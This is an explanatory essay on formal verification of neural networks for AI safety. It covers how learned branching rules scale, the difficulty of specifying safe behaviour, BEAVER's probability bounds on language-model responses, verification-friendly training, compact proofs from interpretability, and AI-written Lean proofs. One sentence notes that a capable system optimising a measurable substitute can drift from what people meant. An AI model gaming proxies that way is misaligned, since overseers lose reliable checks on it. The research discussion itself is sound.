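If each further level of splits doubles the number of final cases, a search tree with d levels has 2^d of them. A rule that divides the number of cases by r then lets the verifier go log2(r) levels deeper in the same time, so a factor of 8 adds three levels.

The table applies this to the average branch counts in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, which introduced Lu and Kumar's GNN.

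| Properties | BaBSR | GNN | Factor | Extra levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 | 286 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Base, medium | 1,405 | 583 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Base, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Wide | 843 | 387 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Deep | 417 | 209 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Halving the running time helps someone with hundreds of queries, but under this assumption it lets the verifier split only one more neuron on each path. A thousandfold speed-up, from any mix of better splits and faster hardware, would let it split ten more, and Base alone has 3,172 ReLUs.

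The assumption is pessimistic, because one split often stabilises other neurons and many cases close early. No one knows how many more splits a typical proof needs when the network doubles in size. But if the number rises in proportion to network size, a constant-factor improvement makes almost no difference to the largest network a verifier can handle.

A rule that lowered the growth rate would help far more. If it reduced 2^d cases to 2^(0.8d), a verifier with time for about a million cases (2^20) could go 25 levels deep instead of 20. With time for 2^40 cases, it could go 50 levels deep instead of 40, so the advantage grows with the size of the problem. A constant factor of 2.5 adds 1.3 levels at either time limit.

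The factors for Base do rise with difficulty, from 2.0 to 2.5, which could be the beginning of such a gain. A curve through the easy and hard results makes the GNN's tree grow as roughly the 0.85th power of BaBSR's. For a property on which BaBSR needs a billion branches, the curve predicts a factor of about 16. Even that optimistic reading buys only four levels out of 30. But a constant factor of about 2.5 fits the medium and hard results nearly as well, and there are several reasons why three difficulty levels cannot settle the matter:

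- BaBSR's average tree grows only about fourfold from the easy set to the hard one, which is just over two doublings.
- Lu and Kumar chose the hard set by BaBSR's running time, and this alone could make the factor rise.
- The branch counts cover only properties that every method solved, which removes the largest searches.
- All three sets use the same classifier, so they show nothing about growth with network size. The factors for Wide and Deep are no higher, although their trees are also smaller.

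Later results on Base with faster bounds are slight evidence against a growth-rate gain. On average, BaBSR's rule examined 1.6 times as many cases as the retrained GNN, while the curve would predict about four times as many. Timeouts cut both counts short, so this is not a clean test either. A proper test would choose properties without using either rule and track this ratio over many doublings, on networks of increasing size.

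There is better evidence that changing the steps of a proof can lower the growth rate, as counting does for the pigeonhole formula. The hope of verifying large networks therefore depends more on finding new kinds of proof than on choosing better splits.

### The specification problem

Even unlimited search would not help without a property to prove. An image classifier can have one that is easy to state, such as that no pixel change below ε alters the label, but it is much harder to say exactly what a chatbot must never do.

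In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove such things. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a passage in which Dickson accepts that AI will probably help prove theorems but sees many of the greatest difficulties earlier, in modelling and specification.

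A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example from software. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a proof that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet would need a specification of every system the program might affect, including bugs that nobody has found yet. Software is the easy case because its behaviour is exact.

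Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A world model and a specification leave the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also calls model weights intractable to reason about, even for a small model of a few billion parameters.

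Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. The argument includes a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, but this proof is not decisive, because SAT is also NP-complete and solvers handle many large formulas.

Supporters concede much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues give harmful advice as an example of something hard to define, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may work until a capable system optimises for it, and then stop matching what people meant. In the reply to critics, supporters say that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, and they recommend the approach for power grids, supply chains and other areas that science describes well.

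For those areas, the reply reasonably answers the complaint that models are never exact. A model only has to predict correctly that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what the exact temperature will be. A monitor can also detect readings that contradict the model and hand control to a simpler backup system.

The same method works less well for biology. Critics say that nobody could prove a piece of DNA safe for humans. Proponents reply that one could instead prove that a virus's proteins cannot get it into a human cell, but they concede that this is beyond current abilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Narrowing a property until it is provable can also leave out part of the danger. This one, for example, would not cover a sequence that codes for a poison.

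AI might also help here, by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them disagree. But no checker can confirm that a specification captures what people want. Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

### Bounding what a language model will say

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles large language models by solving a narrower problem. It computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to one given prompt is acceptable. A separate program, the oracle, decides which responses are acceptable.

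A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER explores the resulting tree of responses:

1. It picks the most probable response, finished or unfinished, that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is finished, the oracle judges it.
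3. The lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable responses found so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total for the unacceptable ones.

Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The true probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.60 and 0.85. If the user requires at least 0.90, the prompt is already provably risky. Proving it safe would require finding acceptable responses whose probabilities add up to at least 0.90, which is hard when responses are long. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the response made up of those tokens has a probability of only about 0.00003.

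Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier based on random sampling, with fewer runs of the model. The team also sampled adversarial contexts around the same requests and concluded, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task at least 42% of such contexts were risky. These results are strong evidence that sound bounds can be practical for large models, at least for exposing risk.

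BEAVER's approach carries over little to verifying networks over a region of inputs. BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters because it runs them exactly and never has to relax their neurons, but changing one word of the prompt requires a new search. Wadhwa and colleagues also acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee is limited by the oracle's accuracy.

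A learned heuristic could not help much here either. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order could resolve every response above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. A learned heuristic that predicted where the unacceptable responses are might still prove a prompt risky sooner.

Verifying a model on many prompts at once would first require defining the region of prompts to cover. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a complete definition of robustness for text an open problem, because no adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning exists. It reports that SMT solvers and abstract interpretation still apply only to small networks, but predicts that some individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become verifiable.

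### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Robust training adds a provable worst-case bound to the training loss. Minimising that bound favours networks whose neurons are clearly active or clearly inactive across the region, which leaves the verifier fewer neurons to split.

Training a network to be easier to verify can slow the growth in the number of cases a proof must check. A proof that needs 40 levels of two-way splits, for example, has about a trillion cases. A branching rule that cuts the number of cases by a factor of 2.5 would leave 440 billion, while training that halves the number of levels would leave about a million. Lu and Kumar's classifiers had already been trained to be easier to verify.

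Training a network to be verifiable usually lowers its accuracy, and the guarantees can still be weak. In the 2018 experiments that trained a classifier together with a learned verifier, the proofs covered fewer than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. The developer also has to know the property before training, so the specification problem remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building formal methods into training, and mention replacing parts of a network with ordinary software that people can verify. Their co-author Steve Omohundro argues in reply to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems if they design their own to be verifiable. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, competitive pressure may keep the systems that most need a guarantee hard to verify.

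### Compact proofs

A verifier that splits neurons does not use what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out the network's method. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then set out to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, not just a small region.

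The networks use a simple method. They give a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, then copy the number that gets the most. A proof can use this by checking combinations of at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof assumes the worst possible effect for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
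|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points weaker. The computation needed to run every input grows exponentially with the length of the list, while the second proof's grows only with the square of the length. No result for a learned branching rule comes close to this improvement, although the task is tiny and people had to find the explanation and write the proof by hand.

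The third proof shows the difficulty. Whatever the explanation leaves out looks like noise, and assuming the worst about it soon makes the bound useless. The noise also compounds in deep networks. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the possible error after ten layers is about 10, even if the actual error stays tiny.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the explanation with a crosscoder, a trained network that describes activity in many layers using one shared set of features. The proof measures how far this description departs from the real network and adds the difference to its error bound. A poor crosscoder therefore loosens the bound without making it false, as poorly predicted multipliers do.

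This gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron. An extra penalty in training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the description's accuracy. That helps, but according to the paper, the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

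Verifiers can also support this kind of research. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses them to find circuits, small parts of a network that provably behave like the whole across a continuous region. A property of the circuit would be easier to prove. But showing that the circuit matches the network is a verification problem on the full network, so the size limit still applies.

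Some of the people closest to the work have become less hopeful about guarantees. Gross says in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that the project began as a way to get proofs and became a way to measure how good an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, writes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It is looking for mathematical explanations that fall short of proof.

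### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do much of the proof writing that held this approach back. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol derived new theorems about attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions. Simple prompts were enough to turn the results into proofs that the proof assistant Lean checked. People started a separate search for one counterexample and tidied the Lean code so others could read and reuse it.

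This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that AI can take over specialist proof work without anyone having to trust the AI. ARIA adds that a proof checker provides good training feedback, because a proof has to hold in all cases and is harder to fake than a passing test.

However, the theorems describe what an architecture can express, not what any trained model does. Mathematicians can choose statements that have neat proofs, but a proof about a particular language model has to deal with billions of trained weights, including the parts that look like noise. An AI prover could do the work in compact proofs that people now do by hand, and it might find structure they have missed. But if a network's good behaviour depends on billions of small effects that no shorter description captures, there may be no short proof to find.
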